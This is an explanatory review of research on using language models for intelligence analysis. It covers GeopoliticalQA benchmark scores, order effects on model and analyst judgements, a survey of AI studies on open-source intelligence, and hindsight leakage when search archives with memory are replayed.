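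Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI added a standard on citing public and commercial data, which also covers services that use AI. These documents set out what analysts should do, but they don't show how often analysts or models do it.

### 5,525 questions about public reports

In *GeopoliticalQA*, Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026) built a test from 415 public English-language reports on subjects such as armed conflict, sanctions and disinformation. The reports come from 122 publishers, including think tanks, official bodies and humanitarian organisations. They date from 2003 to 2026, but 94% are from 2022 or later.

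A model wrote 5,525 questions and reference answers. The researchers then gave six open-weight models the right passages for 250 questions, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 1 to 3. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.56 and Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 2.55, a difference too small to rank them. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B both averaged 2.48, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 2.30 and Mistral Nemo averaged 2.28. The table's last column gives the share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that scored less than 3.

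| Question type | Questions in the test | Flawed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 3,805 | 28% |
| Comparative | 696 | 38% |
| Inferential | 789 | 47% |
| Risk-oriented | 235 | 70% |

The models did worse on questions that required more than finding a fact. The figure for risk is very uncertain, though, because the sample of 250 kept the proportions of the full test and so would have included only about 11 questions about risk. An answer counted as flawed may have had only a minor fault. All of these models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

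Finding the right report was easier. Each of the 15 search systems placed a passage from the right report among its first ten results for at least 93% of questions, but ranked one first for only 74% to 84%. Some of the misses may involve different editions of the same annual report, but the researchers did not check for such near-duplicates.

*GeopoliticalQA* tests dates only incidentally, as in a question about which Soviet-era equipment returned to service during 2023. The instructions for writing questions allowed comparisons only within a single report, not with earlier versions. The test therefore does not show whether a model can tell that an assessment has changed, that one report supersedes another, or that a new report repeats an old one. Solopova and colleagues told the model writing the questions that repetition across news outlets is not independent verification, but they did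 not test whether the answering models understood this.

### When the same evidence arrives in a different order

Two analysts who receive the same reports in different orders should eventually reach the same judgement. If one report multiplies the odds by 4 and another by ½, the result is twice the original odds in either order. In the invented case, the order of events still matters because launchers can move between 1 and 10 March, but once the analyst has both the agent's report and the satellite report, it should not matter which arrived first.

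The order in which people receive evidence can affect their judgment. In a 1946 experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, which *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes, people judged a person from a list of descriptive words, and the words near the start influenced them more. This effect is called primacy. Recency is the opposite effect, in which the latest evidence has more influence. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), later work by Hogarth and Einhorn showed that the sequence of evidence can produce either effect. These findings come from general psychology, so they do not show how strongly trained analysts are affected.

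The evidence on models also comes from other fields:

- *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 consistently showed primacy, though its strength varied greatly. In eight of the ten test conditions, between 10 and 13 of the 13 test items showed it, and the strongest average effect was about five times the weakest.
- *Ask WhAI* (2025) describes a medical case in which a model played a paediatrician who consulted three specialists. Its belief in a diagnosis differed with the order of the consultations. Some of the comparisons came after only one or two consultations, however, so the model had also received different information.

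*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a cleaner design that would suit intelligence reports. The researchers move one strong piece of evidence among four positions and leave the rest of the context unchanged. They take the model's belief when the evidence comes first and subtract its average belief when the evidence comes later. A positive result indicates primacy.

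No one seems to have published such a test with dated intelligence reports. The test would need to change the order in which reports arrive while keeping every event date visible and unchanged. A model that always favoured the last report to arrive would get the invented case right, because the satellite report arrives last. With the same evidence, it would get the case wrong if the partner's summary arrived a day after the satellite report.

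### Little evidence about analysts' decisions

Even a model that handles dates well may not help an analyst make better decisions. Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies, most from 2023 to 2025, in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*. Open-source intelligence comes from publicly or commercially available information. Of the 74 studies, 22 are background reading, including work on quantum computing and surgery, and another four are excluded or peripheral, so there is less evidence than the total suggests.

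The review groups studies by the stages of intelligence work they mainly address, and a study can count towards more than one stage. Fourteen studies deal with collecting information and 12 with analysing it, but only six deal with verification, four with decision support and four with human review. None of the studies of AI agents tested whether human oversight of the agent worked.

The studies show that models can help with sorting. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1 at picking out social media posts relevant to cybersecurity. More realistic work was harder, and in a test based on the workflow of professional threat analysts, no model was good enough at every stage. Only one study measured how often an open-source intelligence system produced fabricated or unsupported statements. The rate was 4%, but the data were private and the conditions favourable.

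The studies with human participants are small. In one, ten professional threat hunters judged fake reports true about as often as real ones, although a fairly simple model had written the fakes. A model could also easily produce many differently worded versions of one false report, and an analyst who relied on wording alone might take them for independent confirmation.

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification and decisions. That is a reasonable precaution given the gaps, but the review identifies no trial showing that this division of labour improves judgements. Such a trial could give analysts the same dated reports with and without a model's help, then compare their judgements and confidence.

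### Searching an old archive with a new memory

Suppose that in June, reviewers ask whether the analyst should have known on 15 March that the launchers had left. The satellite report was dated 12 March but had not reached the analyst by the 15th. Filtering the archive by document date would wrongly include it, so the reviewers need to filter by the day each report became available to the analyst. Whether the agency that took the image should have shared it sooner is a separate question.

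Even in a correctly filtered archive, a search may not return what it would have returned on 15 March. Many search systems record earlier searches and use them to rank results. Suppose the archive also contains a note of 8 March about road closures near the base, which nobody connected with the launchers until the satellite report arrived. Analysts then searched for signs of the move and opened the note many times. A replay of the 15 March search that uses this history could rank the note near the top, although the analyst might never have seen it.

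Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, call this hindsight leakage. They replayed searches over fixed collections of financial and Wikipedia material, and compared two kinds of memory:

- Point-in-time memory contains only searches made before the one being replayed.
- Future-informed memory contains later searches as well.

Both versions searched the same documents with the same ranking method and could use up to 32 remembered searches, which never included the search being replayed. They differed only in the dates of the remembered searches they could use.

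The researchers measured recall as the share of relevant items in the first 100 results. They tested one memory of what earlier searches had returned and another that simulated users clicking on every relevant item. The table gives the change in recall in percentage points, with the range across 12 combinations of collection, search order and search method.

| Comparison | Memory of results | Memory of simulated clicks |
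|---|---|---|
| Point-in-time memory, compared with no memory | −14.37 to −6.57 | +4.65 to +18.96 |
| Future-informed memory, compared with point-in-time | +2.62 to +5.24 | +4.11 to +9.58 |

Later searches improved the score in every case, so they made a useful memory look better than it was and partly hid the damage from a harmful one. For example, if a system finds 80% of the relevant items without memory, 70% with point-in-time memory and 74% with future-informed memory, the real loss is 10 points but the replay shows only 6, so later searches have hidden 40% of the loss. For the memory of results, the hidden share was between 32.7% and 48.4%.

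The searches in these collections had no real dates, so the researchers invented their order. They therefore repeated the test on 592 technical questions with recorded dates, where future-informed memory scored 2.72 points higher than point-in-time memory. The gain was modest, and it was in finding documents rather than answering questions. Its size in an intelligence archive is unknown.

The memory can be rebuilt later, but Zhou and colleagues require every entry to keep the time at which the system recorded it, so that a replay can leave out anything recorded after the search being replayed. They also check what share of the remembered searches came after that search. This share must be zero, even if the later searches don't affect the score. An entry that combines several earlier records takes the time of the latest one.

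A language model used in a review may have learned in training how the events turned out, as with the historical sources described earlier. This is another source of hindsight, which Zhou and colleagues left out of their test. Old web pages may also be gone. ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of sources that may change or disappear, but generally for only one year. For assessments with a stated validity period, the requirement lasts for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. A later review may have the finished assessment and its citations, but not the page the analyst read.
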